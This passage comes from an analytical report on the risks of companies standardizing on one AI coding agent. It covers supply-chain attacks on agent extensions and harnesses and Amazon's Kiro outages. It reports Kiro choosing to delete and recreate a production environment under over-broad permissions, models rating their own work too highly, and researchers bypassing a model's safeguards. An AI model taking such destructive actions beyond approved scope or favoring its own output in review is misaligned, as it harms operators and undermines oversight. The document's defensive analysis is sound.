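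Anthropic's official channels remained clean, and so did Open VSX, the public marketplace from which Cursor gets its extensions. A company that used Claude Code everywhere would have been exposed only where developers installed or updated it through Cursor. A developer who worked entirely with Cursor's agent could also have received the malware, but only because they had kept the Claude Code extension installed as a second agent. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, and the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, according to *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔*.

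According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the malicious code sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's name and the public network address, and tried to set up lasting remote login access. On most machines the login step failed because the extension lacked administrator rights and the code contained errors. The code could still leave the attacker's key and background scripts on the computer, so Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. The 5,000 users are therefore an upper limit on exposure, and the attacker could probably have entered far fewer of their computers.

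Anthropic published version 2.1.314 within hours, and it replaced the compromised one, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Cursor took the whole marketplace offline, rebuilt it and checked the other extensions. It last saw activity from the attacker on November 1 and blocked that attempt.

### Flaws in the harness

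Every installation running an affected version of a harness has the same flaw, but an attacker usually still has to get a malicious project or plugin onto each victim's machine. Exploiting the flaw can then be more reliable than planting instructions in text the model reads, because the attack doesn't have to rely on the model following them.

Products that look separate can share a harness component. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software that runs Amazon Q inside Visual Studio Code, JetBrains editors, Eclipse and Visual Studio. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings could run automatically. A company whose teams used Amazon Q in several of these editors would have had the same flaw in each one.

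Independent vendors have made the same mistake too. Ana Maria Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users of these agents can pin a plugin to an exact version so that nobody can change it without their knowledge. The flaw let the owner of the plugin's repository replace the pinned version with malicious code without the user clicking anything. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* also covers flaws in the four vendors' agents and reports researchers' warnings of an immediate risk to businesses.

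The owner of one popular plugin could therefore have reached users of all four agents, but only those who had installed it. The vendors developed their products separately but solved the same problem in similar ways, as in the experiment where students at two universities wrote separate programs with the same faults.

Different coding agents also rely on some of the same outside software. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, keeps settings inside each project, and some of these settings can make it run commands. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws of this kind across seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched when the article appeared that September.

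Attackers have already used the same idea. Miasma, a self-copying program, used settings files that run commands when a developer opens a project or installs its dependencies. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that Miasma connected one piece of malware to the settings of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, so the attacker did not have to know which tool the developer used. Switching among those three agents would not have blocked the attack. A company would have needed an agent that ignored such files or asked before running them.

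### Updates that make agents worse

A vendor can also harm all its customers' work by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints about poor answers to three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. One began on August 5, 2025, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

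About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers the same model, the share peaked at 0.18%. Two companies using the same agent and model could therefore have had very different experiences depending on who hosted the model.

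Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms by September 16. Somewhat worse answers are harder to notice than CrowdStrike's crashes, because users may blame the task or their own instructions. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

The harness can cause similar trouble, as tests of Qwen Code's 2026 releases showed. Customers have more control over these faults because they can often return to an earlier version of the harness. They can't roll back a fault on the vendor's servers, although they may be able to get the same model from another host.

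### How quickly can a vendor repair every copy?

The same central control that spreads a bad update also helps to remove it. The vendor or registry can withdraw one file and stop all new downloads at once. How long that took varied greatly:

| Case | From release to removal or repair | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, 2025 | About a week | Inactive malicious code in existing installations |
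| Nx, 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Stolen tokens that still worked |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Stolen credentials, and no new release for six days |
| Claude Code in Cursor, 2026 | About 11 hours | The attacker's key and background scripts on some computers |
| Anthropic's routing fault, 2025 | 30 days to the first correction, 42 to reach all its own platforms | Code that agents wrote during the fault |

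An automatic update can replace a bad version, but it can't revoke credentials that the bad version has already stolen. In the Nx case, almost 80% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the evening of August 29, three days after the attack. GitHub then revoked them centrally, and the share fell to about 5%. Wiz, which was contacting victims individually, notified more than 50 large organizations, most of which had not known they were affected. Central revocation was much faster than individual notification, but attackers had already used some of the tokens by then.

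A company can avoid many bad updates by waiting a few days before installing them. PyPI gives three days as an example. Three days would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of Nx, LiteLLM and the Claude Code extension, but not the Amazon Q release, which went unnoticed for six days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a way to get those sooner. If every company waited, fewer users would run into malware early and report it, and the registry would have to rely more on researchers who scan new packages.

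A company with several agents also depends on several vendors to fix flaws. AWS could fix the flaw behind its four Amazon Q plugins by updating one shared component, but the Git flaws needed work from different vendors, and half of those flaws were still unfixed at publication. The company may have to wait for its slowest vendor or switch off that vendor's agent, which is easier when its teams already have another agent that doesn't share the flaw.

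A vulnerability to planted text is harder to fix than a tampered file, because the weakness lies in how models treat what they read. Vyskočil and colleagues note that current training methods can't guarantee that a model will obey a rule it is given. A vendor can still make an attack less likely to succeed by changing the harness. Gemini's harness restricted it to the project folder, which stopped many of the Nx searches even though its model refused less often than Claude. A central vendor can deliver a restriction like that to every customer in one update.

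## What happened when Amazon steered its engineers to one agent?

In November 2025, Amazon recommended Kiro, a coding agent it sells, to all of its thousands of engineers. Over the next four months, press reports linked AI tools to failures at its cloud division, AWS, and at its online store. The public evidence doesn't show that using one agent caused any of these failures. In the two incidents with a known cause, the problems were overly broad permissions and an outdated internal wiki.

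### The Kiro memo

Senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell of the e-commerce business signed the November memo. According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, they made Kiro the company's "recommended AI-native development tool" and asked engineers for feedback to improve it. Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add others. A month earlier, it had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months. Claude Code briefly had the same label, which Amazon removed after a reporter asked about it.

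Some engineers objected, and about 1,500 employees endorsed formally adopting Claude Code in an internal forum thread, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. Company policy discouraged them from using Claude Code for production work, yet some had to sell it to customers through Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from several companies. Kiro ran on Anthropic's Claude models with Amazon's own tooling around them, so the engineers were mostly asking for a different harness rather than a different model.

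Amazon said at the time that about 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro. Amazon's retail division followed 50 of its teams for most of a year, and 90% used Kiro alongside other internal tools, according to a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer.

### The December 2025 incident

In mid-December, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, failed in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. Amazon published a reply the next day. The two accounts compare as follows:

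| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | One system that customers used | Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage, databases or AI services |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What the agent did | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No description |
| Cause | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | User error in the form of a misconfigured role, which could happen with any tool |
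| Other incidents | An earlier one involved Amazon Q, Kiro's predecessor | No second event affected AWS |

Both accounts trace the failure to excessive access, so they differ more in tone than in substance. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither account describes a bug in code that Kiro wrote.

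If the newspaper's sources are correct, user error doesn't fully explain the incident, because Kiro chose the deletion that its access made possible. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage, but an engineer working by hand might have tried a less drastic repair first.

The dispute over a second incident is mainly about where it happened. Amazon had told the Financial Times that the earlier incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". An AWS spokesperson later said it took place elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*.

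If Amazon Q was involved in the earlier incident, as three employees said, then two different agents were involved in incidents within a few months. Both products used Claude models, so a weakness in the model could have contributed to both incidents. But the Financial Times describes a more direct connection through Amazon's permissions. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the usual second approval in either case. Teams that use different agents can still share a permission policy, and a fault in that policy exposes all of them.

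After the December incident, AWS began requiring peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This requirement applies no matter which agent an engineer uses.

### The March 2026 outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted nearly six hours and kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), though most people who can't use a shop don't file a report. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

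The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. Amazon again published a reply and said the newspaper had already corrected some of its first claims.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a "trend of incidents" over recent months | One of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
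| What went wrong | Safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki |
| Connection between incidents | Several shared a "high blast radius", meaning that the damage spread widely | They were separate and unrelated |
| New rule | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements |

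This conflict may arise partly because the briefing note concerned a trend over months, while Amazon's reply concerned outages within about a week. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents even if Amazon's description of that week is accurate. According to Roytburg, someone at Amazon deleted the note's reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing admission.

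The sign-off rule is also uncertain. The Financial Times attributes it to Treadwell's note, but Amazon denied it in its published reply and to Fortune. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. The note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped or narrowed. Amazon has confirmed a separate measure, the peer review that AWS introduced after December.

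Amazon did not name the tool that gave the bad advice or say whether the advice led to the six-hour outage, so nothing published connects the March outages to Kiro. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* is sarcastic about the distinction between bad code and bad advice. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because tests of AI-written code would not have caught an engineer following a wrong instruction. But it doesn't excuse the AI tool, which presented outdated information as usable advice.

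A second agent might not have helped either. Any agent that searched the same wiki could have found the same page. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, different agents likewise copied flaws from insecure code. Updating or deleting the page would have protected users of every tool.

Amazon also said that its systems let one team's error have a "broader impact than it should have". That describes a cascade rather than a common-cause failure, in which several teams would have made the same mistake independently.

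### Did uniformity cause the failures?

If uniformity were to blame, the same fault in the agent should have caused trouble in several teams. None of the published accounts describes this. There are at least four other explanations, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | Published evidence for it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | Most engineers used Kiro | The same fault recurs across teams using Kiro, but rarely in similar teams using other agents |
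| Excess permissions | Both accounts of the December incident | Broad access leads to similar damage with any tool, and restricting it reduces the damage |
| A new tool | Kiro was five months old in December, and the March note mentioned missing safeguards | Incidents per change fall as teams gain experience |
| Faster change | Many retail teams released changes several times as often | Incidents rise, but incidents per change do not |
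| Chance | Amazon called the March incidents unrelated | Similar clusters occurred before engineers used agents |

Permissions are the best explanation for the December incident, since both Amazon and its critics point to them. They explain much less of what happened in March, when the only cause Amazon described in any detail was bad advice.

Faster change could produce more outages even if agents made each change safer. Amazon followed 50 retail teams, and the stronger half released changes to customers at a median of 4.5 times their earlier rate, with some exceeding ten times, according to AI Engineer. Suppose a team makes 400 changes a year and one in 200 causes a serious incident, so it has two incidents a year. At 4.5 times the pace, it would have nine. If an agent also halved the risk of each change, the team would still have 4.5, more than twice as many as before.

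Rogelberg reports that the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Fortune producing code faster could disrupt how a company writes, checks and releases it. Amazon was also cutting staff, including 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day, which Amazon disputed. Having fewer people review more changes could cause outages no matter which agent wrote the code.

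Whether four serious incidents in one week were bad luck depends on how often such incidents normally occur. If the store averages one a week and the incidents are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one week in a year will have four or more. If it averages one every four weeks, the chance is 0.7%. Amazon has not published its average. Large outages also happen without coding agents. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 did far more damage than the December incident, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

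Counting the incidents that involve Kiro would not show whether it makes outages more likely. Amazon said in May 2026 that 83% of its engineers used Kiro, so even if the tool had no effect on outages and its users did the same kinds of work as everyone else, they would be involved in about eight out of ten incidents. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per change with each tool, for changes of similar difficulty made with similar access.

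Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It later stood by a similar statement but provided no data that outsiders could check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

Even good data on incident rates could show only whether Kiro was riskier or safer than another agent, not whether its failures were clustered, because clustered and scattered failures can produce the same average. To detect a monoculture effect, Amazon would have to sort its incidents by cause, date, agent and model version, and then look for the same fault in several teams. It probably has much of the information it needs, because it reviews incidents through its Correction of Error process.

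After the March outages, the analyst Holger Mueller said in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that AI code could spread errors and vulnerabilities more widely if all the large cloud companies relied on the same coding platform. This is plausible, but it concerns a risk across the industry, and Amazon's outages are not an example of it. Mueller also thought that AI code should be judged against the human error rate.

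### What did the May 2026 change diversify?

In May 2026 Amazon opened Claude Code and Codex to its engineers, with both running through Bedrock. Engineers could then choose among three harnesses, but the other layers of the agent varied less.

Claude Code added a new harness around a family of models that Kiro already used. A new harness has some value because the same model can fail on different tasks in different harnesses, but a weakness in the Claude models could still affect users of both products. Codex added more diversity than Claude Code did because it brought both a new harness and OpenAI's models.

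How much protection this gave depends on which tools engineers used. If Kiro still ran only on Claude models, a flaw in those models could reach the 83% who used Kiro even if everyone else chose Codex, and could reach every engineer if the rest chose Claude Code. However, many of the 83% may also have used another agent. They would still be exposed to the flaw, but could switch tools once someone found it.

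Amazon was also retiring an older agent, Amazon Q Developer. AWS stopped accepting new subscribers on May 15 and planned to end support for the editor plugins on April 30, 2027 (Vaughan, 2026, *The Amazon Q Developer Sunset*). Q and Kiro both offered Claude models, so replacing Q with Kiro reduced the number of products more than the variety of models.

The two added tools, Claude Code and Codex, both depend on Bedrock. OpenAI says that when customers use Codex through Bedrock, Bedrock processes all their data, which for Amazon keeps the data on its own cloud service. But a Bedrock outage could stop both tools at once, and Kiro too if it gets its models there. If an AWS failure brought down Bedrock, engineers could lose their agents just when they needed them to repair AWS.

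Using Bedrock would also let Amazon avoid some faults on the model developers' servers. For example, Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 affected a far smaller share of requests on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own service. However, Amazon would depend more on its own servers.

The three agents can share instructions as well. AWS offers a toolkit with more than 100 skills, a file of rules and a connection to its services, all of which work with Claude Code, Codex and Kiro, according to RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026). If Amazon's own teams load it into all three, a mistake in the rules could affect all three agents. The toolkit can also help contain mistakes, because AWS's access controls can distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company could then block an agent from deleting a live system even when the engineer running the agent is allowed to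 delete it.

The two incidents with known causes give little reason to think that the wider choice of agents would have prevented them. Codex with an administrator's permissions could also have deleted the Cost Explorer environment, although it might not have done so. It could also have repeated the outdated advice from the wiki.

### The October 2026 guideline

In October 2026, Amazon's senior engineers revised the guideline that defines a software engineer's role. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026), a vice president and distinguished engineer in the retail business, published a memo explaining the change and summed it up as putting the outcome ahead of the choice of tools. The memo argues that any definition of good AI practice would look dated within a year and could lock engineers into old habits as the technology changed.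 That gives Amazon a reason not to tie the role to one agent, but it isn't a policy of using several.

The memo still expects engineers to use AI and tells those who have not started to do so as soon as possible. But it calls measures such as token use and the adoption of AI tools "deeply flawed", because engineers could raise them without doing better work. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) likewise describes guidance to embrace AI while recognizing when it doesn't help. Amazon had already shut down KiroRank, a leaderboard of token use on Kiro, on May 29, according to the Miami Herald. A leaderboard that counts use of only one agent gives engineers a reason to choose that agent even when another would suit the task better.

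The memo tells engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools that this is "a finding, not a failing". Neely (2026) reports in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that it asks them to write down why, share the explanation with colleagues and take it to their manager. Such reports could help Amazon notice when several teams run into the same fault. But the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. Neely warns that engineers may keep bad news private if low adoption could hurt their careers, and Amazon would then lose some of the reports it needs to recognize a shared fault.

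## Is it safer to standardize on one agent or to run several?

Amazon now offers its engineers three coding agents, but the number of agents matters less than how a company uses them. A company can give different teams different agents, have one agent review another's work, or keep a second agent in case the first stops working. For most companies, the best arrangement is probably one well-secured main agent, some checks that don't rely on a language model, and a small standby. Splitting teams between two agents makes sense mainly where losing every team would be far worse than losing half, and where an attacker who gets into one half can't easily reach the other.

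### The case for one agent

Each agent has its own permission settings, so a company with three agents has to set up every rule three times. Suppose it has 20 rules, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes a live database, and a 1% chance of getting any one setting wrong. With one agent, the chance of at least one mistake is 18%. With three agents and 60 settings, it is 45%. The company also has to recheck the settings when a vendor changes how they work, and some harnesses get several releases a week.

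Investigations are also simpler when every team uses the same agent, because the logs have one format and security staff can learn what normal activity looks like. When the vendor announces a bad version, a single search shows who has it.

Assessing a vendor properly takes time. Amazon's assessment of Codex, for example, took six months. A company that uses one agent can put all of that effort into one vendor and needs only that vendor to fix each flaw.

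A company that allows only one agent can block the rest and treat any other agent found on a laptop as a warning sign. This works only if engineers accept the choice. If they strongly prefer another tool, as many at Amazon did, some may use it through personal accounts that the company can't monitor.

### The case for several

If researchers publish a flaw in an agent before the vendor has fixed it, a company that runs two agents can switch that one off and move its teams to the other. With only one agent, the company has to accept the risk or stop using agents until the fix arrives.

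Running two agents also makes it easier to notice when one gets worse. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, a company with half its teams on another agent could have compared the two groups' results, though it would have needed many similar tasks to tell a modest decline from chance.

Some agents are also better at particular jobs, as Codex was at coordinated changes across a project. A customer that can leave has more leverage when a vendor raises its prices.

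### Splitting the teams

Suppose each of two agents has a 1% chance per year of a serious flaw that affects every team using it, and the flaws are independent. If a company with 200 teams uses only one agent, there is a 1% chance each year that all the teams are affected. If it divides the teams evenly between the two agents, the chance that at least some are affected rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, but the chance that all are affected falls to 0.01² = 0.01%. The expected number of affected teams is two per year either way.

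If the flaws are correlated, the company loses part of this protection:

| Arrangement | Chance that some teams are affected | Chance that all teams are affected |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 1% |
| Two agents, correlation 0 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two agents, correlation 0.1 | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two agents, correlation 0.42 | 1.57% | 0.43% |
| Two agents, correlation 1 | 1% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes a company-wide failure about eleven times as likely as with independent flaws, though still much rarer than with one agent. The earlier figure of 0.42 is for frontier models from different providers judging answers, so the correlation between serious flaws in whole agents could be quite different.

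The table assumes that damage stays with the teams whose agent failed. If an attacker who gets in through either agent can always reach the whole company, for example with a shared administrator password, then a flaw in either agent compromises the whole company. If flaws are independent, the chance of this is 1.99%, about twice the risk with one agent.

Splitting the teams between two agents lowers the chance of losing the whole company only if an attacker in one half reaches the other less than 50% of the time. This threshold stays the same however correlated the agents' failures are, because each percentage point that correlation adds to the chance of both failing takes two points off the chance that only one fails.

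Splitting teams between two agents lowers the average loss only if a failure in every team costs more than twice as much as a failure in half of them. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs $1 million if it affects half the teams and $5 million if it affects all of them. The average annual loss is $50,000 with one agent and $20,300 with two independent agents. The $29,700 saved would hardly pay for the staff time needed to run a second agent. If the losses were a hundred times larger, the saving would be about $3 million, which could pay for that time.

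Both agents must also be as safe as the single one would have been. If dividing the security staff's attention raises each agent's risk from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of affected teams rises from one to two per year. Splitting then reduces the expected damage only if a failure affecting every team does more than about four times as much damage as one affecting half of them.

A company that splits its teams between two agents gets more protection from giving one to the teams that run a product and the other to the teams that run its backup than from assigning agents at random. The two groups also need separate credentials, or the second agent may only give an attacker another way in.

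### A second agent as reviewer

A reviewing agent helps if it notices flaws that the writing agent tends to introduce. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to this situation. For a task x, b(x) is the chance that the writer introduces a flaw of a given kind, and t(x) is the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the share in which a flaw gets through is

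escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same tasks where the writer tends to introduce them.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes, 9,000 of them ordinary and 1,000 involving memory management. It introduces a flaw in 1% of the ordinary changes and 11% of the memory changes, which makes 90 + 110 = 200 flaws. A reviewer running the same model misses 10% of flaws in ordinary changes and 60% in memory changes. Its average miss rate across all 10,000 changes is 15%, so if the agent's and reviewer's errors were independent, 30 of the 200 flaws would get through. The reviewer actually misses 9 flaws in ordinary changes and 66 in memory changes, for a total of 75.

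Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the two figures:

ratio = escape rate / (writer's flaw rate × reviewer's miss rate on planted flaws)

Someone other than the writing agent has to plant the test flaws, so that the miss rate doesn't already reflect the writer's habits. If the flaws are planted in the same proportions as the changes, the ratio here is 0.75% / (2% × 15%) = 2.5, because the reviewer misses 37.5% of the writer's flaws but only 15% of the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the reviewer catches the writer's flaws more often than the planted ones.

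The next table compares three reviewers on the same 200 flaws. The last column assumes that the same model has already reviewed the code once and that each new review is a fresh attempt.

| Reviewer | Misses in ordinary changes | Misses in memory changes | Ratio | Flaws left if it reviews alone | Flaws left after a same-model review too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 10% | 60% | 2.5 | 75 | about 40 |
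| Different model | 12% | 42% | 1.9 | 57 | about 29 |
| Memory checker | 100% | 10% | 0.55 | 101 | about 16 |

The memory checker is the worst reviewer on its own because it ignores nine-tenths of the changes, but it is the best addition to a first review because it catches most of the flaws that both models tend to miss. The figures are invented, but they show why a company should choose a second check that catches what the first one misses, even if the second check scores poorly overall.

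#### Tools that aren't models

Three kinds of conventional tool can supply such a check. A static analyzer searches code for patterns that break fixed rules. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification. None of them relies on a language model's learned patterns of normal code, so Ghanem argues that they can check independently for the kinds of flaw they cover.

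But analyzers, fuzzers and proofs have limited coverage. An analyzer can find a dangerous memory operation but not a missing permission check that only the company's own rules require. A fuzzer can miss a program that leaks data without crashing. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong, and it relies on assumptions about the hardware and the software that builds the program. These checks are also less independent of the coding agent if it writes the specification or decides which warnings to ignore.

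#### Models that favor their own work

Ghanem cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models recognized their own writing and rated it higher than human judges did. The bias grew with a model's ability to recognize its own output. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favored other models that resembled them, so a reviewing model from another company could be biased too if it resembles the coding agent.

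An agent that prefers its own writing may still notice security flaws in its own code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the code, the agents found 69.9% of the flaws they had copied, so self-review is useful. The evidence on bias is a better reason to add an independent review than to skip self-review.

In *AI monocultures*, Friedman compares self-review to letting the same employee start and approve a payment. Friedman runs Qodo, which sells code review tools, and so has an interest in the conclusion. But Friedman concedes that changing vendors won't necessarily help if the underlying models share training data. Ghanem makes the same point and recommends measuring the ratio for each pair of agents.

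#### Using the ratio

A good ratio doesn't prove that a reviewer is good. A reviewer that misses every flaw has a ratio of exactly 1, because it misses the writer's flaws and the planted ones at the same rate. Companies also need to look at the miss rate.

Ghanem also recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of flaw. In the example, the same-model reviewer would have a ratio of 1 for both ordinary and memory flaws, since it misses 60% of memory flaws no matter who introduced them. Readers would see the danger only in the 60% miss rate, not in the ratios.

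Measuring either figure takes a fair number of known flaws. A gap between 37.5% and 15% could easily be luck with 20 of the writer's flaws and 20 planted ones, but would be unlikely to be luck with 100 of each. Ghanem wants companies to repeat the measurement after every model change, which would be a lot of work for a small company.

Ghanem's paper hypothesizes that agents for writing, defending and testing code fail together, but it reports no experiment. The tests of programs written by different models support part of this hypothesis, because voting achieved less than half of the expected gain.

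Human reviewers can also provide an independent check, but they may be less independent if they read the agent's verdict first. Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's.

### A standby for outages

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. Claude Code and Codex went down with them. The times below come from the companies' own notices, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026):

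| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude Code | About 13:23 | By 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 for some services | Outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | Routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages, which began seven minutes apart, may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage. Three months earlier, SpaceX had rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center, to Anthropic, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

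However, Anthropic did not name the supplier, and Xinhua notes that nobody had confirmed a common cause. OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour later and looks like a separate fault. CircleID says that users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google's service history showed no matching incident.

Three independent outages at the same time would be surprising unless outages are very frequent. If three services each failed independently for three hours once a month, all three would be down at once about once in 1,600 years. If each failed once a week, it would happen about once in 20 years. Outages at two services that each failed weekly would overlap nearly twice a year, so a shared fault at Claude and Grok plus an unrelated one at OpenAI is more plausible than three separate faults. Real outages probably cluster in working hours, which would make overlaps more common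 than these estimates.

Competing services have failed together because they shared a supplier. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, kept users out of both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare traced the fault to a configuration file that had grown too large for its software, a failure much like CrowdStrike's.

Even on September 3, a standby agent could have helped. Claude's outage lasted about 173 minutes, and the first ChatGPT and Codex outage overlapped with it for 34 minutes. A company that normally used Claude Code could have worked with Codex for up to 139 minutes, or 80% of the outage, minus any time lost to OpenAI's later errors.

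A tool that offers several companies' models is an unreliable backup when those models fail together. Cursor announced that some of its services had stopped because the models behind them had failed, according to 快科技's *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时！智谱X平台发文：我们还在线* (2026). The Chinese developer Zhipu posted "We are still up" during the outage. A company that wants a backup with few shared suppliers could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it would have to maintain the machines and would probably get a weaker agent.

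### Withdrawn access

An outage usually ends within hours, but a vendor or government can cut off access to a model for much longer. In June 2025, the coding tool Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive.

A year later, on June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

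According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) instead links the restrictions to a Pentagon warning that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Customers could hardly have planned for either. Fable 5 returned to Claude Code on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order, and customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer.

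TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* describes this as the overnight loss of a business-critical capability. That seems exaggerated for a model that had been available for three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a team using Claude Code could return to the one it had used the week before. The easiest backup for a withdrawn model may be an older model in the same harness.

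This would not help if a government restricted a whole company, and a second American vendor might not help either. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Customers outside the United States have more reason than American ones to consider a standby from another country or one they run themselves.

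When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a stricter filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and passed them to an older model. Teams that had waited for Fable 5 therefore had to test it again.

An AI provider can also lose access to the computers that run its model. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX can end its agreement with Anthropic early if it gives enough notice, according to 凤凰网科技. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, so Anthropic would have a lot of capacity to replace. Its customers might notice slower service or tighter limits.

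### What switching costs

Instruction files, skills and tool connections often move easily between agents, but permission settings, credentials, security approval and engineers' habits are harder to transfer. A company that keeps its knowledge in ordinary documents has less to rebuild when it switches than one that keeps it in a single vendor's product, although any mistakes in those documents carry over to the new agent.

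Whether switching agents is worthwhile depends on how long the first one is unavailable. Suppose engineers work at half their normal speed without an agent, and each needs four hours to set up an unfamiliar one, with no other work done during setup. Switching then saves time only if the outage lasts more than eight working hours. It would not have saved time on September 3, but it would have for anyone who lost their only agent for three weeks.

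A company could prepare by having each engineer practice with the standby agent for eight hours a year. That would take 16,000 hours, as much work as the company loses in 16 hours without its main agent. Training only the 50 engineers who handle emergencies, and who most need a working agent during an outage, would take 400 hours.

A standby agent also has to be secure while nobody is using it, because malware can start an idle agent, as it did in the Nx attack. An organization is therefore safer if it assesses and configures the standby in advance but installs it on few machines and issues its credentials only when needed.

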